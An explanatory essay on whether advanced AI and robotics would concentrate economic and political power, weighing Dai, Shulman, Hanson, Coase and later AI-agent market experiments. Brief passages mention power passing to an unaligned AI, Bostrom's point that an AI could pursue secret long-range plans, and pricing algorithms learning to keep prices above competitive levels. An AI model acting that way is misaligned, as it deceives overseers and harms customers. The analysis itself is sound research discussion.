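# Does advanced AI centralise power? The argument from coordinated robotic industry

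## What exactly is the argument?

The argument is that once AI and robots can do the work of miners, engineers, factory hands and soldiers, a single AI could run all of that work under one plan. Proponents say such an economy would produce more than one made up of many separate people and firms, and that power would concentrate with whoever controlled the AI. They usually have in mind either AGI (artificial general intelligence), which can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, or superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Most also assume that the AI is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what a particular person or group wants. Without that assumption, the power might go to the AI itself, which is a separate worry.

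### Where the idea came from

Carl Shulman set out an early version of the argument at an Oxford seminar in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and in a paper that year, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He considered brain emulations, software models that mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. Because emulations can be copied, an operator could save one at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold. It would also protect the copies' loyalty, because the operator could test one version thoroughly and replace every copy before its experiences changed its values. He called a group of copies willing to live this way a superorganism, and pointed out that such copies could staff "an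 ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force".

The economist Robin Hanson, who had been writing about emulations since the 1990s, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman had at most given reasons to expect somewhat larger organisations, not ones on the scale of a civilisation. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the same gains, and that copies that keep reverting to one original lose whatever each of them learned on its own job.

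In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point about AI in general. Human organisations lose some of the gains from growth to bureaucracy and divided loyalties. An AI whose parts all share its aims would lose less, and it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. Wei Dai applied the idea to whole countries in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Purely on efficiency grounds, Dai saw no reason not to let copies of one AGI control everything, and expected some governments to notice this, nationalise their productive resources and hand them to one AGI.

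Since 2025 the discussion has turned to robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call the accelerating growth that would follow once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves an "industrial explosion". In a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill, both of the research group Forethought, asked whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in an industrial explosion. *How fast could robot production scale up*, from the research group Epoch AI, examines how quickly factories could make robots.

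### The argument in five steps

1. Machines can replace people in mining, energy, manufacturing and fighting. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview that Luisa Rodriguez summarised, imagines converting car factories to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime, while superintelligences in a data centre steer the welding and assembly.
2. Copies of one AI coordinate more cheaply than people do, because they want the same thing and need not bargain with or spy on one another.
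3. One coordinated industry therefore produces more than many separate ones.
4. Competitors must copy it or fall behind. Shulman doubted that a national ban would hold: if economies can double in weeks, a major advantage in productivity or growth could quickly give one nation most of the world's economic and military power.
5. The controller no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The careers charity 80,000 Hours points out, in *Extreme power concentration*, that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such undertakings have to persuade their workers that the goal is at least acceptable. An AI workforce removes that need.

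Replacing workers with robots is enough on its own to remove their leverage. An owner whose robots do everything has nothing to fear from a strike, however many other owners there are. But a hundred such owners still need one another as suppliers, customers and allies. The argument needs cheap coordination, higher output and forced imitation (steps 2 to 4) to get from many owners to one controller who needs nobody. Most of the economic dispute is about these steps.

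Forced imitation also works differently for firms and for countries. A firm with higher costs loses its customers and closes, so a cost advantage of a few per cent might decide a market. A country with lower output is poorer, but poor countries often last a very long time. The threat to a country is force, and Shulman thought that a large enough lead could let the leading power disarm the others. To force imitation, the gap between countries would therefore have to be large enough to matter in a war.

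### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

Whether one organisation can out-produce many is an old question in economics. Ronald Coase took it up in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), which the University of Chicago's business school, in *Nobel Laureate Ronald Coase*, credits with founding the study of transaction costs. Economists of the day held that prices coordinate production. Coase observed that this isn't true inside a firm, where a workman moves from one department to another because a manager orders him to. He asked why firms have managers if prices coordinate production so well.

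His answer was that using the market has costs. A restaurant owner could find a cook, a waiter and a dishwasher every afternoon, compare what each one charges and agree terms for the night. It is much cheaper to hire them once, on a contract that lets the owner tell them, within limits, what to do. Coase then asked why one big firm does not produce everything, from the wheat to the restaurant meal. His reasons were that as a firm grows, each extra activity is harder to organise, the owner makes more mistakes in allocating people and money, and some workers ask for more pay than they would in a small firm. So a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market or organising it in another firm.

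Coase notes in a footnote that the telephone makes it cheaper to manage people at a distance, which favours large firms, but also cheaper to find and deal with outsiders, which favours small ones. The effect on the size of firms depends on which cost falls further. The same applies to AI, since software that can supervise ten thousand robots can presumably negotiate ten thousand contracts as well. AI favours one coordinated industry only if it cuts the cost of organising by more than it cuts the cost of trading.

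Economies of scale make growth worthwhile because average cost falls as an organisation produces more. OpenStax's *Costs in the Long Run* gives the example of an alarm clock that costs $12 to make in a factory producing 1,000 of them, $8 in one producing 2,000 and $4 in one producing 5,000. Some of the savings come from geometry. A pipe with twice the circumference takes about twice the material and carries four times the volume. Diseconomies of scale occur when average cost rises with output, typically because layers of managers lose touch with the workers and with each other.

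For one organisation to beat all the others, average cost has to keep falling up to the scale of a whole economy. An example from the same textbook shows why. Customers buy a million dishwashers a year, and the cheapest size of factory makes 10,000, so the market has room for a hundred factories. If instead every factory making between 5,000 and 20,000 had the same average cost, anywhere from 50 to 200 producers could survive. Similarly, if AI only removed the inefficiencies of very large organisations, average cost would stop rising with size, and large and small producers could coexist.

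The drag comes partly from the principal-agent problem, the loss that arises when someone who acts for another has different aims and knows things the other does not. A family that pays a builder by the hour cannot easily tell how long a wall should take, and the builder earns more by going slowly. The family can visit the site to check and the builder can offer a guarantee, but some waste will remain. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains. They found the problem in every organisation and at every level of management.

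Proponents suggest using intent-aligned copies, since workers who want exactly what the owner wants need no monitoring. This would address one cause of diseconomies of scale. Hanson objected that workers with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Loyalty also doesn't solve Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, the difficulty of gathering into one mind facts that are scattered among many people.

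### Two changes at once

People often make the case by comparing today's economy with a fully automated economy under one controller. The two differ both in who does the work and in who makes the decisions.

| | Distributed control | Central control |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | A market economy of today, with many firms and their employees | A Soviet-style planned economy |
| Robotic labour | Many owners, each with their own AI and robots, who trade with one another | One AI that runs mines, power plants, factories and robotic soldiers to a single plan |

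The total gain from the top left of the table to the bottom right is the sum of two parts:

total gain = (distributed robots − distributed people) + (central robots − distributed robots)

An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose today's economy produces 100, an economy of many robot owners would produce 1,000, and one central robotic industry would produce 1,050. The central industry would produce more than ten times as much as today's economy, but 900 of the extra 950 would come from the robots and only 50 from central control. If the central industry produced 900 instead, it would still produce nine times as much as today's economy, but centralising would have reduced output by 100.

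The relevant comparison is therefore along the bottom row, between central and distributed robotic industry. Kokotajlo's prediction that the first to build a superintelligent robot economy will gain enormous economic and military advantages does not settle it, because a country with a thousand competing robot firms could also be first. The Soviet record does not settle it either. OpenStax describes Soviet plants that were so large they were grossly inefficient, but that kept going because planners shielded them from competition. This is evidence about central control of people, and according to step 2, copies of one AI would not have people's coordination costs.

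In a distributed robotic economy, each firm could already staff itself with loyal copies and coordinate them easily. A single controller could then reduce only the losses that arise when firms deal with one another. The case for centralising is therefore harder to make than it seems when the comparison is with firms staffed by humans.

### Three things that "centralise power" can mean

The word "power" changes meaning across the five steps. Decisions are centralised when one decision-maker makes the choices about production that many people or firms used to make locally. Ownership is concentrated when a few people or bodies own most of the productive assets, whoever makes the daily decisions. Political power is concentrated when a few people can decide what happens to everyone else without needing their consent.

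In a valley of a hundred farms, decisions, ownership and coercive power could each be centralised without the others. Only decisions are centralised if every farmer owns a farm but all of them let a shared AI choose what to plant and when to harvest, provided they elect the board that oversees it and can leave. Only ownership is centralised if one family buys all the land and leases it to a hundred tenants, who plant what they please and elect a council that taxes the family. Only coercive power is centralised if a militia occupies the valley and the farmers keep their land and planting plans, but the commander can jail any of them and nobody can remove him.

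Large companies already show the first kind of separation, since a few managers run assets that belong to many shareholders. Jensen and Meckling built their theory around the frictions this causes. For AI, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho distinguishes two routes to centralised power in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). In the first, a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy and turn their wealth into political influence, which depends on how well they can keep competitors from catching up. In the second, elites stop needing the population for production or war, and so lose their reason to keep democratic and egalitarian institutions. Carvalho holds that the second route does not depend on shielding from competition.

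The case for a single plan is a case for centralised decisions. A parliament could own the AI that draws up the plan, or every citizen could hold a share in it. Showing that the most productive plan would lead to an unaccountable ruler requires a further argument about who controls the AI and whether anyone can remove them.

### What "naturally" would have to mean

The claim that advanced AI naturally centralises power means that people following ordinary motives, such as profit and the fear of falling behind, will bring centralisation about unless somebody acts to stop them. In the same sense, fields in much of Europe naturally turn into woodland, though farmers prevent this by mowing every year. Shulman similarly expected superorganisms to predominate "barring some scheme of global governance".

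The claim that advanced AI naturally centralises power is weaker than the claim that it inevitably does, and different evidence counts against it. 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, calls it far from guaranteed and lists reasons why power might stay distributed by default. AI might turn out less capable than expected, or people might distrust it too much to deploy it widely. Either would mean that the tendency is weak. The list also includes regulation, but that would hold the tendency back rather than show that it is weak, because officials have to enforce even existing laws against the wishes of whoever stands to gain. A critic who shows that competition law could break up a single robotic industry has therefore refuted only the claim of inevitability. Refuting the weaker claim requires showing that the tendency doesn't exist,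 for instance because many separate owners of robots would produce just as much.

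## Why might one AI-run organisation beat many separate firms?

Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI would remove most of the cost of organising work inside a firm. In Coase's account, that cost is what stops firms growing, so they could then grow far larger than they do today.

### Dai's argument

1. Large companies already have advantages over small ones. Dai names fixed costs, which a bigger company spreads over more output, network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, and the gains when monopolies in different industries merge.
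2. Among humans, the cost of coordination grows faster than headcount. Past some size it outweighs the advantages, and the company stops growing.
3. Much of this cost exists because people have different aims.
4. Copies of one AGI that are all intent-aligned to the chief executive would share the same aims.
5. A company with such copies as its workers would lose most of the brake on its size and keep growing.

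Coordination work could grow faster than headcount because the number of pairs of people who might need to brief or check on each other does. Ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950, so a tenfold rise in headcount brings a 110-fold rise in pairs. Managers and departments exist partly so that most pairs never have to deal with each other. This keeps the actual coordination work well below what the number of pairs suggests, but each layer of managers adds some work too. Dai doesn't measure how fast this work grows, and relies on the observation that companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. Other factors, such as competition law or the size of the market, could also explain that.

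Dai expects shared aims to eliminate almost all of a company's internal coordination costs, meaning the ones that come from differences in values:

- Monitoring and auditing. Companies pay for supervisors and auditors because employees may shirk or steal.
- Hidden information. The seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer low prices and owners of good cars keep them. Similarly, a department head who could manage with ten staff may ask for fifteen.
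- Costly signalling. Employees stay late to look productive because managers can't easily see who is.
- Office politics, for which Dai points to *Moral Mazes*, a study of how managers get ahead in large corporations.
- Bad habits that nobody can fix alone. Two departments may both hoard spare parts because each expects the other to, though both would gain by sharing.

Mergers between monopolies would also remove the mark-ups that they charge each other.

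Dai later gave an example of how hidden information prevents worthwhile sales. A monopolist who knew the most each customer would pay could charge each of them a penny less and make every worthwhile sale. Customers won't reveal that amount, because anyone who named a high figure would have to pay it. The monopolist therefore sets one price for everybody and loses the customers who would have paid more than the product cost to make but less than that price. Copies of one AGI could ask each other and get an honest answer.

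Bostrom had already argued that an AI with "perfectly loyal parts" could also keep its inventions to itself for longer and pursue secret long-range plans.

Shulman's 2010 version concerned brain emulations, and in it loyalty replaces some of the enforcement that courts provide now. An operator might train thousands of copies of an emulation in different ways and keep the best. The operator would need to earn back the cost of training, but an improved emulation that cared only about itself would copy itself freely until its wages fell to the cost of running it. Patents might prevent this, but they would require a lot of policing. Members of a superorganism, a group of emulations with shared aims, would hold back from copying themselves because they share those aims.

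Dai thought that AGI could support larger organisations than emulations could. The best emulation for each job would often come from a different person, with different values, so an operator would have to trade skill against loyalty. Copies of an AGI could probably specialise and stay loyal. Hanson's reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, casts some doubt on this. He observed that teams and firms share values much more closely than nations do, and that when the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may also drift apart. Finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of resources.

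### What merging saves when firms have market power

The mark-up argument is the only part of Dai's case that can be tested with a few lines of algebra. Suppose a monopoly mine sells ore to a monopoly factory, which turns each unit of ore into one unit of a finished product. Mining costs 20 a unit, the factory pays only for ore, and customers buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q.

If the mine charges w for ore, the factory earns (100 − Q − w) × Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − w)/2. The mine can work this out, so it charges 60, the price that maximises its own profit, (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2. The factory then buys 20 units and sells them at 80. Each firm has added a mark-up without taking into account that this reduces the other's sales.

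A merged company values ore at its actual cost of 20. It maximises (100 − Q − 20) × Q by selling 40 units at 60 each. Its profit is higher than the two separate firms' combined profits, and its customers pay less. If many mines and many factories competed instead, the price would fall to the cost of 20, and customers would buy 80 units.

| | Units sold | Price | Total profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
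| Monopoly mine and monopoly factory | 20 | 80 | 1,200 | 200 |
| One merged monopoly | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Competing mines and competing factories | 80 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 |

The customers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. Merging raises the total gain from 1,400 to 2,400, but competition between separate firms raises it to 3,200.

The gain from merging therefore exists only where firms already have market power, and in this example both firms need it. If the mines competed and sold ore at 20, a monopoly factory would already sell 40 units at 60 and would gain nothing by buying a mine. The losses grow as the chain of monopolies gets longer. A monopoly railway between the mine and the factory, with no costs of its own, would add a third mark-up and halve sales again, to 10 units. In an automated economy with a single supplier of each of ore,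 power, chips and robots, merging those suppliers would bring a large gain.

The mine and the factory could also fix the problem with a better contract. The mine could sell ore at 20 and charge a flat fee of 1,000. The factory would then sell 40 units at 60 and keep 600 after the fee, up from 400, and the mine would earn 1,000, up from 800. To agree on the fee, both need a good estimate of what customers will pay, and each has a reason to misstate what it knows. AI could make this kind of negotiation easier.

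Dai goes further and says that all such inefficiencies disappear if a single AGI controls the whole economy. This seems right for ore that goes into the controller's own robots. But a controller selling to outsiders would still charge them 60 rather than 20, because it would earn more that way, unless its owner chose otherwise.

### Different aims, or a plan too big to explain?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument in Dai's post compelling but questioned how much shared aims would solve. In the comments, he pointed out that different copies of an AGI would still have different knowledge and skills, and that sharing information between them could be inefficient. Dai thought this inefficiency would be much smaller than the one caused by people hiding what they know.

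Shah was less sure. In Shah's experience, the trouble in large companies was that the company's plan, so far as there was one, was too large and complex to understand easily, not that people disagreed with the company's aims. Even perfectly loyal workers might do best without knowing the full plan, because explaining it to all of them would take too much effort.

If Dai is right, loyal AI workers remove most of what limits a company's size, but if Shah is right, the limit rises only to the extent that AI is better than people at passing on and digesting information. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that it will be much better. People talk slowly and know more than they can put into words, whereas artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly. But a larger organisation has more information to exchange, so faster communication raises the limit without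 necessarily removing it.

Dai's answer to the complexity problem was that a big organisation could copy the structure of a market instead of having everybody follow one detailed plan. The idea comes from a puzzle that Hanson posed in *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He compared a dozen separate companies with a dozen divisions of one company. Each division keeps its own accounts, its manager gets the same incentives as an independent chief executive, and investors can buy shares that track a single division. The overall chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordination would bring a gain. In theory the divisions should do at least as well as the separate companies, yet Hanson read the data on profits as showing that the largest firms would do better if they split up.

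Hanson considered two possible explanations. Divisions may be unable to reproduce the accounts, incentives and investor scrutiny of a real company. Or they may be able to, but chief executives won't leave them alone, because a boss with little to do deserves less pay and status. He found the second more plausible. This supports Dai's argument, since an AI chief executive that wanted only what the owner wanted would have no status to protect. If the first explanation is right, replacing the boss with an AI doesn't obviously help.

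Dai added internal prices, the prices that parts of one organisation charge each other. In the example above, the mining division would charge the factory division 20 for ore. The factory division would decide for itself how much to buy, so nobody at the top would need to know how the factory works.

Shah objected that divisions of one company survive or fail together, so the company loses the information that comes from watching which independent firms succeed. Dai replied that each division would keep separate profit and loss accounts and that the company could close those that lost money. Shah had imagined each division becoming the only supplier of its product inside the company, leaving nothing to replace a bad one with, but was not confident that this would happen. By the end Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems outweigh the other obstacles. Dai still had some doubt,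 because Hanson had written that even workers with perfectly matched values could coordinate poorly and had not answered when Dai asked what the other obstacles were. Neither side had measurements, so the exchange settles little.

One organisation could roughly match a market by using its divisions to imitate one, but this weakens the case for central control in two ways. If central management rarely steps in, the organisation's advantage over separate firms is limited to what those interventions add, which may not be much. And an organisation that leaves nearly all choices to its divisions has concentrated ownership without centralising decisions.

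A small experiment with AI models supports Shah's worry about complexity. According to the essay *Why Coase Needs Hayek* (2026), Rohit Krishnan gave 15 tasks in coding, reasoning and synthesis to AI models under three arrangements. A strong model working alone averaged 7.2 out of 10 and cost $1.69 in total. A strong model acting as manager, which split each task among three workers and then criticised and combined their answers, averaged 6.7 and cost $5.33. A market in which three models bid for each task also averaged 7.2, and cost $1.34. The workers had no salaries to protect or bosses to please, so conflicting aims are an unlikely cause of the manager's poor result. The manager did best on a job that could be divided cleanly, and on other tasks it lost quality in dividing and recombining the work. Fifteen tasks is a very small sample. The whole market could also have run inside one company,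 so the result is evidence about how to organise AI workers, not about who should own them.

### AI also makes it cheaper to deal with outsiders

Dai's argument covers only the cost of organising inside the firm. AI can also do the work that makes markets costly to use, such as comparing suppliers, bargaining, writing contracts and checking that the other party delivers.

Economists had this debate about computers in the 1980s. In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986, full version 1987), Malone, Yates and Benjamin predicted that information technology would shift business from firms to markets. They reasoned that an outside supplier usually produces more cheaply, because it spreads its equipment over many buyers, while a firm's own department is easier to coordinate with. If computers make all coordination easier, the department's advantage shrinks while the supplier's remains.

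As an invented example, suppose a part costs 95 to make in-house plus 10 to coordinate, and 80 to make outside plus 30 to coordinate. Making it in-house is cheaper, at 105 against 110. If AI halved both coordination costs, buying would become cheaper, at 95 against 100. If loyal AI workers eliminated the in-house coordination cost, as Dai roughly expects, making the part would cost 95. Buying would then be cheaper only if AI also cut the cost of dealing with the supplier from 30 to less than 15.

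The argument for buying from specialist suppliers applies better to a single company than to a whole economy. A carmaker that makes its own tyres makes fewer than a tyre company that supplies everyone, so each one costs it more. An organisation that ran the entire economy would include every carmaker, so it could build tyre plants as large as any independent supplier's. To beat it, separate firms would need some other advantage, such as the pressure of competition or better local knowledge.

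Malone and colleagues cited airline tickets as an early case of the shift. After computerised reservation systems arrived, the share of bookings made through travel agents rather than the airlines' own sales departments rose from 35% to 70%. But a few large firms owned the marketplace. United Airlines built a system that sold only United flights, and American Airlines answered with one that listed every airline but put American first. Rival airlines and the regulator eventually forced both to drop the bias, but the two owners kept charging other airlines for the service. So even when trade moves from firms to markets, whoever owns the marketplace can gain power.

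The same paper described hypothetical "automated buyers' agents" that would search for flights according to each traveller's preferences. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) study the effects of such agents, which now exist. They expect agents to do, at very low marginal cost, the work that makes markets costly, and so to change what firms make themselves and what they buy. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI services for fields such as law and accounting. Customers used to buy a complete package because fitting the components together cost more than the seller's premium. An AI agent can do the fitting, so customers will pay only for the parts that are hard for the agent.

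Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, takes the decentralising view furthest in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines everyone having an AI that bargains for them. A family whose child has asthma could have its agent set a high price for diesel trucks on its street, and a truck's agent would pay the fee or choose another route. Ten thousand residents could form a bargaining group against a polluting factory almost instantly. Krier thinks the idea of a single AGI running everything repeats the central planner's mistake. Using one large general model for every small task is expensive, so he expects many cheaper, specialised systems. That is a good reason to have many models, but one owner could own them all, and if Dai is right that copies can specialise and stay loyal, they would still act as one organisation.

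### How well do AI agents trade?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiators on real goods. The company had its Claude model interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each a budget of $100. The employees' AI agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants rated the deals as fair on average. Nearly half said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were cooperative colleagues who met in the office to swap the goods, so nobody needed to enforce a contract.

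People with the better AI also got better deals in the experiment. In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic assigned some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair. If this holds in larger markets, easier bargaining through AI would keep firms separate but still move wealth towards the owners of the best models.

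AI traders did worse in a more formal test. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment that helped show how well human markets work. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers, each knowing only their own limit price, made offers in turn over five rounds, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an asking price. In theory, they should make six trades a round at $2.00. Human traders in the original experiment came close, and by the last round their prices varied by only 3.5% around that level.

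None of the three AI models that Struski and colleagues tried produced an efficient market. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini did best, capturing 91% of the possible gains from trade in the last round, with prices varying by 11.7%. The larger GPT-5.4 captured 67% in its best round and 36% in its worst. Its agents kept improving their offers a cent at a time and often never closed the deal. Shahidi and colleagues had noted that agents can negotiate for much longer than people because their time costs little, but here the longer negotiation seems to have hurt the results. This may be partly because the agents were told to maximise profit, with no guidance on weighing a better price against the risk of no sale. Better models or instructions might well solve this, but as of 2026 low-cost AI negotiators don't automatically produce an efficient market.

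AI could also give separate firms more market power. Hadfield and Koh describe research in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cite evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. If AI-run mines and factories did the same, the mark-ups from the earlier example would return, and firms would again gain from merging.

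Earlier forecasts about markets give another reason for caution. Prices for the same product stayed far apart even after the internet made them easy to compare, though many economists had expected them to converge, according to Shahidi and colleagues. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could even widen the differences by finding each customer a product that suits them so well that its seller can charge more. Sellers may also make prices harder to compare, and applications that take little effort to write can overwhelm the people who have to read them, as already happens to employers when applicants use AI to write cover letters.

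### What decides which cost falls faster?

Dealing with an outsider takes searching, drafting and checking, and the two parties also have different interests. AI makes the work cheaper both inside firms and between them, but shared aims remove the conflict of interest only inside a firm. An agent loyal to the buyer still won't tell the seller's agent how much the buyer would pay, however capable both agents are. Avoiding this conflict is the one advantage in Dai's argument that remains when every firm has its own loyal AI workers, and its size depends on several things.

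A single organisation's advantage depends partly on whether separate owners can check each other's AIs. People can't read each other's minds before signing a contract, but programs could inspect each other's code. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which programs that do this cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player normally gains by betraying the other. Obadia (2026) has drawn up a research programme for the British government's research agency ARIA on agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf. If such checks work, firms could trust each other nearly as much as divisions of one company do. At present the law has no registration system for AI agents and no settled rules on who is liable when one breaks a contract. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) also lists model errors, failures in the protocols that connect agents, and gaps in the records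 that auditors need as problems.

Specialised equipment can also favour a single owner. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) explains the economist Oliver Williamson's view that the choice between buying and making depends on how specialised the investment is, how hard the contract is to specify and monitor, and how often the deal recurs. If a smelter can process ore from only one mine, the mine's owner can demand better terms once the smelter is built, so one company tends to own both. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that AI will shrink firms unevenly for this reason, with specialised and tightly connected activities staying together. Purpose-built plants that supply each other around the clock would favour one owner, while robots that can switch from welding cars to assembling turbines would favour separate owners, because a robot firm that fell out with one customer could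 work for another.

Responsibility can also keep work inside a firm. A hospital might buy a diagnosis cheaply from an outside AI, but it would still have to defend that diagnosis if a patient sued. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that comparing only the costs of assembling components and writing contracts leaves out this responsibility.

Finally, large firms may have advantages unrelated to coordination. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which AI workers produce data as they work, the firm uses the data to improve them, and it copies each improvement to every worker. They also cite a model in which, as AI makes it cheaper for one firm to hold many different skills, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones spanning many industries. The feedback loop would favour the biggest robot operator if operators keep their data to themselves. If they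 instead rent their AI from a common supplier that learns from all of them, small operators would improve as fast as large ones, and the supplier would have the advantage of scale.

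## Is AI moving decisions to the centre of firms?

Dai's case for very large organisations depends on what workers want, but another case depends on what they know. Head offices leave many decisions to local staff because the staff know things that the head office doesn't, and because nobody at the top could absorb all that information. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and Harvard argue that AI able to do all the thinking that people do would weaken both reasons. They therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers.

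### Who should own the cafés?

In one of their examples, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, and either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. Owning a café means having the right to decide anything the contract doesn't cover, so the model doesn't separate concentrated ownership from centralised decisions.

Contracts leave a lot open. No contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Events run in this order:

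1. The three parties agree on who owns the cafés.
2. Each makes investments that no contract can enforce, such as learning local tastes or building up a network of suppliers.
3. They run the cafés together and split the proceeds.

The parties cooperate in step 3 whoever owns the cafés, so ownership affects output only through how much each of them invests in step 2. How they split the profit depends on what each could earn if the cooperation broke down. A manager who owns a café could carry on alone and still benefit from knowing the neighbourhood, so they have more reason to learn about it than a manager who doesn't own one.

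The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Imagine that the three parties arrive in random order and each receives whatever their arrival adds, then average over the six possible orders. A manager arrives before headquarters in half of the orders, and then adds only what they could earn alone. In one order out of six the manager arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and in one out of three the manager arrives last. So for each extra bit of effort, a manager receives

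1/3 × (its value with everyone present) + 1/6 × (its value with headquarters only) + 1/2 × (its value alone)

Two numbers describe the business:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from joint direction. Effort is worth λ times as much when the manager and headquarters control both cafés as when they control one. If λ is 1, running the cafés together adds nothing.
- α (alpha) is what a manager can achieve alone, as a share of what the same effort would bring at that café with headquarters' help. It runs from 0 to 1.

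Suppose a bit of extra effort is worth 60 when the manager and headquarters run one café, and α is 0.2, so the effort is worth 12 to the manager alone. If the manager owns the café, the last two terms of the formula come to 60/6 + 12/2 = 16. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has no fallback, but headquarters contributes the second café too, so the terms come to 60λ/6 = 10λ. The first term is the same either way, so managers try harder under central ownership if λ is above 1.6.

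The general condition is λ > 1 + 3α. The 3 is the ratio of the fallback's weight in the formula, a half, to the weight of the partnership with headquarters, a sixth. If α is 0.5, λ has to exceed 2.5. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so when the condition holds, all three parties invest more and produce more under central ownership.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a λ below the threshold doesn't show that local ownership is better. With α at 0.2 and λ at 1.5, for example, managers would put in slightly less effort under central ownership and headquarters would put in more, and the gain from headquarters' extra effort could outweigh the loss from managers' reduced effort.

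### When headquarters can't learn what managers know

In the next version of the model, each manager has knowledge that the café needs and that can't pass to anyone else. If the manager leaves, the café stands idle even if headquarters owns it. The gain from joint direction then drops out of the formula. In the example, a manager's terms come to 10 under central ownership and 16 under local ownership, while headquarters' incentives are the same in both. Local ownership produces more however large λ is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's knowledge problem. The result is so clear-cut because the model assumes a café is worthless without its original manager, whereas a real chain would hire somebody else and lose some customers.

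AI could make such knowledge transferable by reading undigitised records, learning from recordings of skilled workers, and finding patterns that no person would notice. Headquarters could then own both the café and the knowledge, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α would apply again. This makes central ownership possible, but not necessarily better. At a workshop, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented a simpler version with one entrepreneur and one headquarters, in which the better owner of transferable knowledge depends on whose investment adds more.

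A headquarters might also have all the information and be unable to use it in time. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can process information from only K of them. Only K managers benefit from joint direction, but all N lose their fallback. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

| Cafés (N) | Cafés headquarters can process (K) | What a manager can do alone (α) | λ must exceed |
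|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 12.04 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, because models can read the equivalent of hundreds of pages at once and look up facts in very large data sets. With ten cafés and α at 0.2, raising K from 5 to 10 halves the bar. But the bar is proportional to N/K, so it doubles if a headquarters doubles its capacity while taking on four times as many units. The model also assumes that λ is the same for a pair of cafés as for a hundred of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest treating λ as a lower estimate of the gains. They don't estimate λ, α or K for any real firm, so we can use the model to tell which way AI would push ownership if it changed these numbers, but not whether a particular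 industry is above the bar.

### The managers can't talk to each other

The model also favours headquarters by not allowing the two managers to cooperate without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig defend central coordination partly on cost, since a headquarters spares managers from dealing with each other in pairs. Headquarters can also enforce its contracts by threatening to cut a manager off from the whole network.

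Suppose we extend the model so that the two managers can cooperate directly, and that doing so multiplies what each could achieve alone by the same λ. The bar becomes (1 + 2α)/(1 − α), rising from 1.6 to 1.75 if α is 0.2 and from 2.5 to 4 if α is 0.5. So ruling out direct cooperation makes little difference when managers depend heavily on headquarters, but a large one when they don't. AI agents that find partners and negotiate for their owners, like those in Anthropic's Project Deal, would make it easier for managers to cooperate directly.

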